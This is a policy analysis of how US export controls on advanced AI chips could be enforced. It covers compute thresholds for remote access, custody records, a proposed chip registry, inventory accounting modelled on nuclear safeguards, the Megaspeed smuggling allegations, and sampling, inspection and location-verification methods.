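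Companies reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Shipments probably stopped more because of the country licences than the 12,000,000 threshold, since even a single server bound for Malaysia may now need a licence. The threshold is a more plausible reason for the operators' attempts to sell.

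Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. An export rule applies only to chips that leave the country, so chips that stay there don't add to anyone's total.

### What operators have to find out

An operator can work out its TPP in an afternoon, but the duty to get a licence also depends on what the parties know about the customer. In US export law, "knowledge" includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A data centre that never asks who owns its largest tenant therefore has a poor defence if it claims ignorance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes BIS's growing emphasis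 on this full definition as the most important trend in enforcement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, an operator has to establish:

- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly
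- whether the customer passes its access on to someone else
- how much capacity each of these companies can use, in TPP

Most of this is the kind of company research that bank compliance staff do every day, and it takes no knowledge of AI. The test of headquarters and ultimate parent isn't new. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to supply chips to such companies. Chip sellers should therefore have had procedures for applying the test, but a data centre that only rented out capacity may have none.

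The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold a year later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Chips still count after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own servers, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content doesn't apply. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they face restrictions on future exports. The law firm calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals of this kind "contestable".

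One exemption makes the count much less useful. The licence requirement doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. If two Chinese tenants rented identical clusters of 2,000 H100s, one to recommend videos and the other to train a language model, the operator would need a licence only for the second. Counting chips can't distinguish the two uses, so the operator has to find out what each tenant is running, and an inspector who doubts the answer needs someone who understands the software.

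### One site or two, one customer or two

Operators have to add up the TPP at "linked data centers" as if they were one site. Morrison Foerster's summary describes these as sites whose network connections let them pool resources, spread work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. Without this rule, a company could stay under the threshold by splitting its chips among several buildings.

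Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in each of two buildings in Johor. Each building provides 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the buildings are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. An inspector can count the 800 chips but can't see whether the software treats the buildings as one. The definition also joins three activities with "and", so an operator might argue that sites which balance workloads but keep their data separate aren't linked. Network diagrams would help show whether the sites are linked, as would a simple trial that uses one customer account to start jobs in both buildings. Alternatively, BIS could presume that all of an operator's sites in a country are linked unless the operator proves that they aren't. This would catch some sites that are separate, but inspectors wouldn't have to analyse networks.

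Shared capacity is hard to count even in a single building. A cloud company may let a customer use up to 500 chips at a time from a pool of 5,000 without assigning it specific ones. An inspector could then count either the 500 chips in the contract or the 5,000 in the pool. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators of several sites consider separating the compute that serves listed-country customers from the rest, which would at least give inspectors a definite set of chips to count.

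It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to significant compute for "an entity" and elsewhere to significant volumes for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. This would require a licence only if the threshold applied to the combined total. A combined threshold is simpler to enforce because nobody has to prove that two tenants are secretly the same company.

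An inspector still has to identify which tenants' chips belong in the total. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can hide who benefits from chips licensed for sale to China. They could also hide who benefits from rented chips. If a tenant is registered in Singapore with a local director and no visible Chinese shareholder, the inspector would leave its chips out of the total until someone traced its money.

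BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a much more ambitious use of TPP in January 2025, shortly before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into close allies, countries under an arms embargo and everyone else. It capped, in TPP, the computing power that exporters could send to the last group.

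| What the limit applied to | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's imports in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| A country's imports from 2025 to 2027 under ordinary licences | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| One approved company's imports into a country by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

Large cloud companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for a status exempting them from the country caps. In exchange, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required them to place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside this group of countries. BIS measured that power as the aggregate TPP of the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. For certain sales within the group, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the buyer had to promise not to move the chips out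 of the group or rent them to anyone outside it. BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment if the cumulative total exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

These limits required different records. A seller could check the annual limit for one buyer largely from that buyer's orders. Checking the 25% limit required a worldwide inventory of a company's chips, which the company could supply and an auditor could sample. Enforcing a country cap required a running total of what every exporter had sent to that country, which only BIS could keep.

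Nobody found out whether BIS could have managed it, because the bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The application instructions of August 2026 still told exporters to file a separate application for each country with a TPP allocation. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier rule.

A cap in TPP also allows fewer chips as chips get faster. This suits a regulator who wants to limit total capacity, but it surprises buyers who count servers. The November 2026 threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Diffusion Rule counted chips sold to ordinary buyers and the new rule counts chips made available to companies from embargoed countries.

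### Where the arithmetic misleads

TPP rests on the assumption that a chip runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. This holds for the H100 and the B200, but Nvidia gave the B300 extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic. In its rack-sized systems, the B300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 40,000, and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. BIS requires exporters to use the format with the highest TPP, so everyone gets the same answer. But developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run models, so the official figure overstates the chip's capacity by half for a company that trains in 16-bit arithmetic.

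Comparisons between manufacturers are less reliable than those within one manufacturer's range. AMD's MI300X has a rated 16-bit speed of about 1,307 trillion operations per second, which makes its TPP about a third higher than the H100's. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested both chips on plain matrix multiplication in late 2024, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion and the H100 about 720 trillion. AMD has improved its software since then, so the gap may be smaller or gone. A regulator could correct for these differences by using measured speeds, but it would have to repeat the tests with every software update, and manufacturers would dispute the results. The rated speed is less accurate, but it doesn't change.

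TPP doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although it has about three-quarters more memory and is noticeably better at running large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) partly addressed this in its January rule on sales to China, published in the *Federal Register*. To qualify for case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can read its memory, and manufacturers print it on the same data sheet, so a clerk can check the second limit with one more lookup. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as a qualifying chip, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

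Networking is harder to include. A thousand H100s joined by fast cables can train a large model together, while the same chips in a thousand separate offices can't do so efficiently, yet both groups have the same TPP. BIS's original 2022 rule limited the speed of the links between chips, but the bureau dropped that limit a year later, after Nvidia had produced versions of its chips with slower links to get under it. The "linked data centers" provision uses connections only to determine which sites to add together, so it doesn't distinguish a well-connected cluster from a poorly connected one of the same size.

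Finally, TPP is a rate, so it doesn't measure whether the chips are switched on or for how long. A Chinese tenant that uses 760 H100s for an hour appears to exceed the November threshold, while one that uses 700 all year stays below it, despite getting about 8,000 times as much work out of its chips.

Broken chips can matter when a total is close to the limit. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to their memory. Suppose an inspector finds 770 H100s set aside for a Chinese tenant, and the operator says 15 are dead. The remaining 755 come to 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, and the inspector can't easily test the 15. An agency can avoid the argument by counting every chip on the premises, working or not, until the operator produces a receipt showing that the manufacturer or a recycler has taken it away.

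## Custody records: who held which chip, and when

An AI chip usually passes through several companies in several countries before it is scrapped. Each company keeps documents about the chip to get paid, clear customs or claim on a warranty, and the last is a recycler's receipt. A custody record combines these documents into a single history of the chip.

### From factory to scrap

Custody records start at the factory. In an early proposal for tracking AI chips, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity for the magazine Asterisk noted that fewer than two dozen plants in the world could produce them. Manufacturers already give each chip a unique number that is fairly hard to remove.

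| Stage | Main documents | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Production and test records with the chip's number | Manufacturer and chip designer |
| Server builder | Build record linking the chips' numbers to the server's serial number | Server builder |
| Export | Licence, purchase order, invoice, buyer's statement of intended use, export filing | Exporter; BIS also has the licence and the filing |
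| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Carrier, sender and recipient |
| Distributor or reseller | Receiving report, stock log, resale invoice | Distributor or reseller |
| Data centre | Receiving log, inventory with serial numbers, rack map | Owner or operator |
| Repair | Return form, number of the replacement chip | Owner and manufacturer |
| Scrap | Certificate of destruction | Recycler and last owner |

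Avellar and Grunewald describe how an official or auditor could check the export and transport stages for a sample of chips. The checker first compares the licence with the seller's invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement to see whether the companies, quantities and destinations match. The checker then compares those papers with the waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. Suppose a licence allows 800 chips to go to a company in Johor. The invoice and the waybill should both list 100 eight-chip servers. If the receiving report lists only 92, someone has to explain the other 64 chips.

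This is ordinary freight auditing, and it works best when the documents come from companies that have no reason to lie for one another. But Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, so the method is useful mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication. They would also limit it to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, because tracking every chip through every reseller would be impractical.

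Overseas manufacturing creates another gap in the records. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports, from an interview with a Georgetown University researcher, that most AI chips sold abroad are American designs made outside the United States, which makes it harder for US law enforcement to notice or stop a diversion. American export filings cover goods that leave the United States, so a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia may never generate one.

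Custody records can look complete and still be wrong, as a case from late 2026 shows. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, said that a server found in Shanghai had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The company said it had an export licence. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes contrary evidence from Chinese financing records. One record listed a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, as security for a $14 million loan. Another named Gigabyte in connection with a server at the same site. An auditor who checked only the exporter's papers would probably have found nothing wrong.

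### Who answers for a resold chip

Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does with their products unless they have "knowledge", in the broad legal sense, that the reseller intends to divert them. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because American export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. Acting alone, BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller. A criminal case requires an indictment, and usually an arrest abroad and an extradition.

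Most of these powers are useful only once BIS knows about the resale. Export controls depend on officials detecting diversion through other countries, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do this. A buyer in Singapore that legally sells 200 servers to another company in Singapore generally has no duty to tell BIS, so the bureau's records still list the first buyer as the holder.

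### What a chip registry would contain

A chip registry would close that gap with a central database that someone updates every time a chip changes hands. The published proposals are fairly thin on detail. Asterisk's version holds each chip's number and owner, and also tracks damaged and retired chips. Avellar and Grunewald want serial numbers and owners, mainly so that officials can pick chips at random and ask to see them. For a clerk to follow a chip from the entry alone, it would probably need to hold:

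- the serial number, model and total processing performance (TPP)
- the owner and, if different, the company that operates the chip
- the address of the site
- the date of each transfer, with the invoice and waybill numbers
- the chip's status, such as in transit, installed, in storage, under repair or destroyed

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied the idea in 2024, separates registering new chips from reporting later transfers. Registration is easier because Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Several large cloud companies also design their own chips, but they mostly rent them out rather than sell them, so few of these chips change owners.

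Transfers are much harder to track, because many of them take place between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for making such companies report their sales to each other. The US government could expand the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some foreign goods made with American technology, and cut off companies that refuse to report. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to that as surveillance of their businesses. They might more readily accept a registry run by an international agency or an industry association, though according to Asterisk a government agency is the most plausible operator.

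A registry should require both the seller and the buyer to report each transfer. If only the seller reports, it can name a buyer that doesn't exist. Software can compare the two sets of reports and list the sales that only one side has confirmed. The law could also hold the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt, which would give honest sellers a reason to make sure their customers report.

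Chips sold before the registry opens are a serious problem because there are so many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The registry's operator would have to set a deadline for owners to declare their chips, then compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales and warranty records. Some chips would never be declared, perhaps because their owners had gone bankrupt, had sold them without keeping records, or were hiding them. The operator could list those chips as "last known with" a particular buyer, and the manufacturer could refuse to repair them until someone registers them. The undeclared chips would matter less each year as they wear out.

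Part of this system already exists. BIS lets approved data centres, called validated end users, receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Other buyers have no such duty, because the general record-keeping rules don't cover inventories. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend the requirement to them.

### The inventory equation

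People who propose tracking chips often cite the accounting system that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for uranium and plutonium. Under this system, the operator of a nuclear plant divides it into material balance areas, each with a definite boundary, and records everything that crosses in or out. For chips, a balance area could be a server hall, a warehouse or a repair depot.

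The operator updates the books with every delivery and removal. At intervals, often once a year, the operator counts or measures everything in the area, and inspectors check the result. The calculation takes one line:

Inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

Suppose a data centre had 10,000 chips at its last count.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
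| Received | + 2,400 |
| Shipped out | − 300 |
| Scrapped | − 45 |
| On the books | 12,055 |
| Counted | 11,900 |
| Inventory difference | 155 |

The missing 155 chips are 1.3% of the stock and, at $30,000 each, would be worth about $4.7 million, but ordinary errors may explain the gap. Perhaps a supplier had invoiced 12 eight-chip servers (96 chips) that were still at the airport on the day of the count. Another 40 chips might have gone to the manufacturer for repair without anyone recording it. The people counting might have missed a storeroom with two servers (16 chips), and a clerk might have entered three replacement chips twice. Those errors add up to 155, and an inspector could easily confirm each one from a waybill, a return form, a second visit or a search for duplicate serial numbers.

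Nuclear plant operators often find it harder to explain differences between their records and their stock because they handle powders and liquids, which they can only measure approximately. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error on that amount is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors count one by one. The expected difference is zero, and an inspector who compares serial numbers can tell which chips are missing as well as how many.

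The list matters because a total can hide missing or unregistered chips. If 170 chips had vanished and 15 unregistered ones had turned up, the count would still be 155 short. A dishonest manager could also replace 155 missing H100s with old, cheap chips, and a simple count would then show no shortfall.

Someone can also hide a theft by recording the stolen chips as scrapped or shipped out. Balance areas help catch this because one area's removals have to appear in records elsewhere. The 300 chips that left this site should be in another company's receipts, and a recycler should have certificates for the 45 it destroyed. A regulator who audits one site at a time loses most of that protection.

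Agencies should be wary of setting an allowable difference as a percentage. One percent is about 120 chips at this site, but 1,000 at a site with 100,000 chips, which is more than the 759 H100s that can trigger a licence requirement under the November 2026 rule on remote access. The IAEA judges nuclear losses against a fixed quantity of material for much the same reason.

### The sites that Iraq never declared

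In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in place, so the inventory equation worked correctly for the material it covered. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared facilities, some in the same complex. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave them much wider access.

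Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure partly on mechanical inspections tied to individual facilities. The IAEA later moved towards judging each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. In 1997 the agency's board also approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary.

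The timing of inspections was another weakness. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract weapons-grade uranium from declared reactor fuel, but the war stopped it. Likewise, if a chip owner reports its stock twice a year, a missing chip could go unreported for up to six months.

Hidden data centres should be somewhat easier to detect than Iraq's nuclear programme was, if the registry tracks chips from the factory onward. Iraq had its own uranium, whereas almost no country can make advanced AI chips. Suppose manufacturers and importers report that 500,000 chips have entered a country, and the declared sites there hold 430,000. Officials then know that 70,000 are missing, but not which building to search. This method doesn't work for chips that never entered the registry, such as those Huawei makes in China or those that smugglers moved before the registry opened.

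### A full database that few people examined

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has long had something close to a registry for opioids. At least every quarter, manufacturers and distributors must report their sales of drugs such as oxycodone to a database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. The reports identify the pharmacy that received each shipment. The DEA could therefore see how many pills reached a town, which no single distributor could do.

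Investigators for the House Energy and Commerce Committee found alarming records of opioid shipments to Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. Distributors had sent two pharmacies there 20.8 million pills between 2006 and 2016, or roughly 7,000 for each resident.

Official reviews criticized how the DEA used such information. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2019 that the agency had been slow to respond to the rise in opioid abuse and hadn't made full use of its data systems. In 2020 GAO found that the DEA did only limited analysis of the industry's reports on its own initiative, and recommended that it use algorithms more to find suspicious patterns. Distributors could have noticed some of the patterns themselves if they had known how much their competitors were sending to the same pharmacy. In 2018 Congress required the DEA to share those totals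 with them.

ARCOS was very useful later, when states and cities sued the drug companies and used the data to show where the pills had gone, but this came after the deaths. Convergence Analysis predicts that a global chip registry would quickly reduce smuggling. The history of ARCOS suggests that it would do so only if someone also had the job of searching the registry and the power to hold a shipment.

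Even a simple search can be useful. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company that bought the servers didn't have the capacity to store or use them all. A clerk with a list of purchases and the size of each buyer's data centres could have flagged that. BIS could run this comparison automatically every night and send the results to a named official, who would have to approve or stop the next shipment.

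### How many chips have reached China

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents, a figure that is easy to confuse with the other two chip counts.

Epoch AI worked out its figure in two ways. It started with a list of smuggling cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation takes 80% of the allegations as accurate and assumes that 25% of smuggling comes to light:

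157,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 500,000 chips

A detection rate of 10% gives nearly 1.3 million, and a rate of 80% gives 157,000. Nobody knows the true rate. Epoch AI based its choice partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for smugglers who supply their customers directly. Epoch AI drew random values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of totals, and combined the results of the two methods. The medians were about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the list of cases and 700,000 for the black market.

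The agreement is reassuring, but the evidence behind both numbers is weak. Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list, and Epoch AI notes that most of the allegations are unproven. The market method borrows many of its assumptions from a report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, but it considered the sellers' claims about their stock incomplete and probably unreliable. The total is almost certainly in the hundreds of thousands, but the figure of 450,000 is a rough estimate.

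Comparing two countries' trade statistics can also reveal signs of smuggling, and a customs clerk can do it in an afternoon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different product codes or goods that travel through a third port.

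Tracing individual shipments is much slower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved.

### Megaspeed and its missing 50,000 chips

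Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, was founded in 2023 and soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

A gap that large is hard to explain by typing errors, but it doesn't prove smuggling. The catalogue would omit chips in warehouses, in transit or at sites Nvidia didn't visit, as well as any that Megaspeed had legally resold. Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 chips in its list of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

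The official investigation has moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited it together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. If a registry had existed, Commerce could have looked up the sales the day it opened the investigation.

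Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026, after the FBI asked for help in tracing chips. They found empty server racks and no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). Someone may have moved the chips to China, or the chips may never have arrived in Indonesia. Genuine receiving logs from the building would help to settle which is right.

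On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) says the department is likely to refuse any request to sell the company American goods. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the official notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that diversion took place. Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke local law. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls.

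Within days, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). On 8 December, US prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case and tied it to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). They allege that a Super Micro co-founder had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. In April, the co-founder pleaded not guilty to the original charges. Prosecutors haven't charged Huang but are investigating her alleged involvement.

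If the allegation is true, Super Micro's invoices would have shown a buyer in Japan, and a search of its records for Megaspeed's name could have missed the servers. Epoch AI had also treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate cases, so its total may count some chips twice.

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A list of serial numbers would be much more useful than a total, because investigators could compare it with the sales records of Nvidia and every server builder, including sales to the alleged front company. A total alone would be of little use, since nobody outside Megaspeed could tell which chips it included.

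## Checking the records: samples, visits and remote location tests

A list of serial numbers is useful only if someone checks that the chips on it are actually at the site. A full count at a large site could take weeks, but an inspector who picks chips at random can detect a sizeable loss with a few hundred checks. It is harder to confirm that each chip checked is the one on the list, especially at sites that are too expensive to visit.

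### How many chips to check

Suppose a site lists N chips, D of them are missing, and an inspector checks n chips at random. Any particular missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all D escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The agency decides what chance of finding nothing it will accept, called β, and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

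The IAEA uses the same approximation to plan its checks on nuclear material. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing (D = 100) and β is 5%, β^(1/D) is about 0.9705, so the sample size n is 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705), or about 295 chips.

| Missing chips, out of 10,000 | Checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,057 | 2,589 | 3,690 |
| 100 | 228 | 295 | 450 |
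| 500 | 46 | 60 | 92 |

The size of the site has little effect on the number of checks needed to detect the loss of a given share of its chips. For a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, the inspector needs about 295 checks at a site with 10,000 chips and about 300 at a site with 100,000. Smaller losses take more checks to find, and the same chance of noticing one missing chip in 10,000 would take 9,500. The agency therefore has to decide how large a loss it wants to detect. If it uses the remote-access rule's threshold of 759 H100s, 40 checks are enough at the smaller site and about 394 at the larger one.

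The formula holds only if the inspector chooses the chips at random. An owner who picks them, or learns the selection early enough to prepare, can make sure the sample shows no problems. The identifiers must also be genuine. If the inspector would recognize a substitute only half the time, 590 checks are needed instead of 295. The list must be complete too, because a chip that nobody listed can't turn up in the sample. Random checks at Iraq's declared nuclear sites, however many, would not have found the undeclared ones.

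A thief is likely to take whole servers rather than single chips, so the chance of detecting a theft depends mainly on how many servers an inspector checks. If 13 of the site's 1,250 servers are missing, checking all eight chips in each of 37 servers takes 296 checks and has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 257 servers raises the chance to 95% with fewer checks, although it involves much more walking.

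If an inspector finds one chip missing from a sample of 295, the total number missing could plausibly be anywhere from one to nearly 200. The inspector should therefore count all the chips.

### Site visits

Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends its export licence, inventory, rack map and delivery logs, along with the names of the employees who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors find a random sample of chips, compare the serial numbers with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. They then write a report on any discrepancies.

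At three minutes each, 295 checks take about 15 hours, which two inspectors could finish in a long day. A full count would take 500 hours. The inspectors must be able to use a spreadsheet and find a label, and a technician from the site can open the servers for them. Most of the cost is travel and staff time. BIS has few officers abroad, and they also check many other products, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports. Visits are also intrusive because inspectors walk through a building that may hold several customers' equipment.

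A visit can be useful even without a list. If a company has bought a very large number of chips, an inspector can see whether the building could hold them.

The main weakness of inspections is deception. In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about the equipment at a site. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the people they meet and check that the equipment works. A stronger test, called attestation, uses the secret cryptographic key inside each advanced AI chip. The chip signs a new message with its key, and the inspector's software confirms that the signature belongs to that chip. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and attestation to confirm the result.

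### Video inspections

An agency can avoid the travel by filming the server hall continuously with fixed cameras, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Each camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other's recording. Installation is intrusive, but inspectors rarely need to return afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald note that cameras built to the IAEA's standard aren't sold commercially, and they couldn't confirm that the best ordinary model they found records its location and the time.

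Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions remotely. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, read out a serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. The auditor needs no more training than for a visit, and the company gives up less privacy because the auditor doesn't enter the building. Checking hundreds of chips this way would still take many hours.

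Both methods are vulnerable to AI-generated video. Unexpected instructions make it hard to pass off an old recording as live, but they offer less protection against software that alters a live picture. The auditor can also have chips sign messages during the call. This proves which chips signed, but does not prove that they are in the room shown on the screen.

### Asking for chips back

An agency can also ask owners to send it a few chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

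The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but it doesn't guarantee it, since a flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

They argue that returns would be a small burden because data centres already replace faulty chips. An American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s needed to replace about 0.45% of them each year. Chips that train large models probably fail more often. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, chip faults occurred at a rate equivalent to about 6% of the chips a year, though not every fault requires a replacement.

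Requiring sites to return chips is much more practical for checking a country than a single building, because the burden is smaller when requests are spread widely. A site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year at the lower rate, so a request for 295 would equal more than six years of replacements. In a country with 500,000 registered chips, BIS could request 300 from across the country and have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip if 5,000 were missing. Those sites would already replace about 2,250 chips a year, so the requests would add about 13%.

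The embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to spot a substitute chip bearing the right serial number. At $30,000 each, 300 chips are worth $9 million, so somebody would have to insure them. Newer products are awkward to send, because the owner of a GB200 would have to remove the whole board. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS lend owners replacements and start in a few countries with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

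### Timing a chip's reply

The cheapest way to check the location of many chips is to measure how quickly they reply to a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, and officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

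Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The delay covers a round trip, so each millisecond allows at most 100 km of distance. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within about 300 km, a range that includes Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

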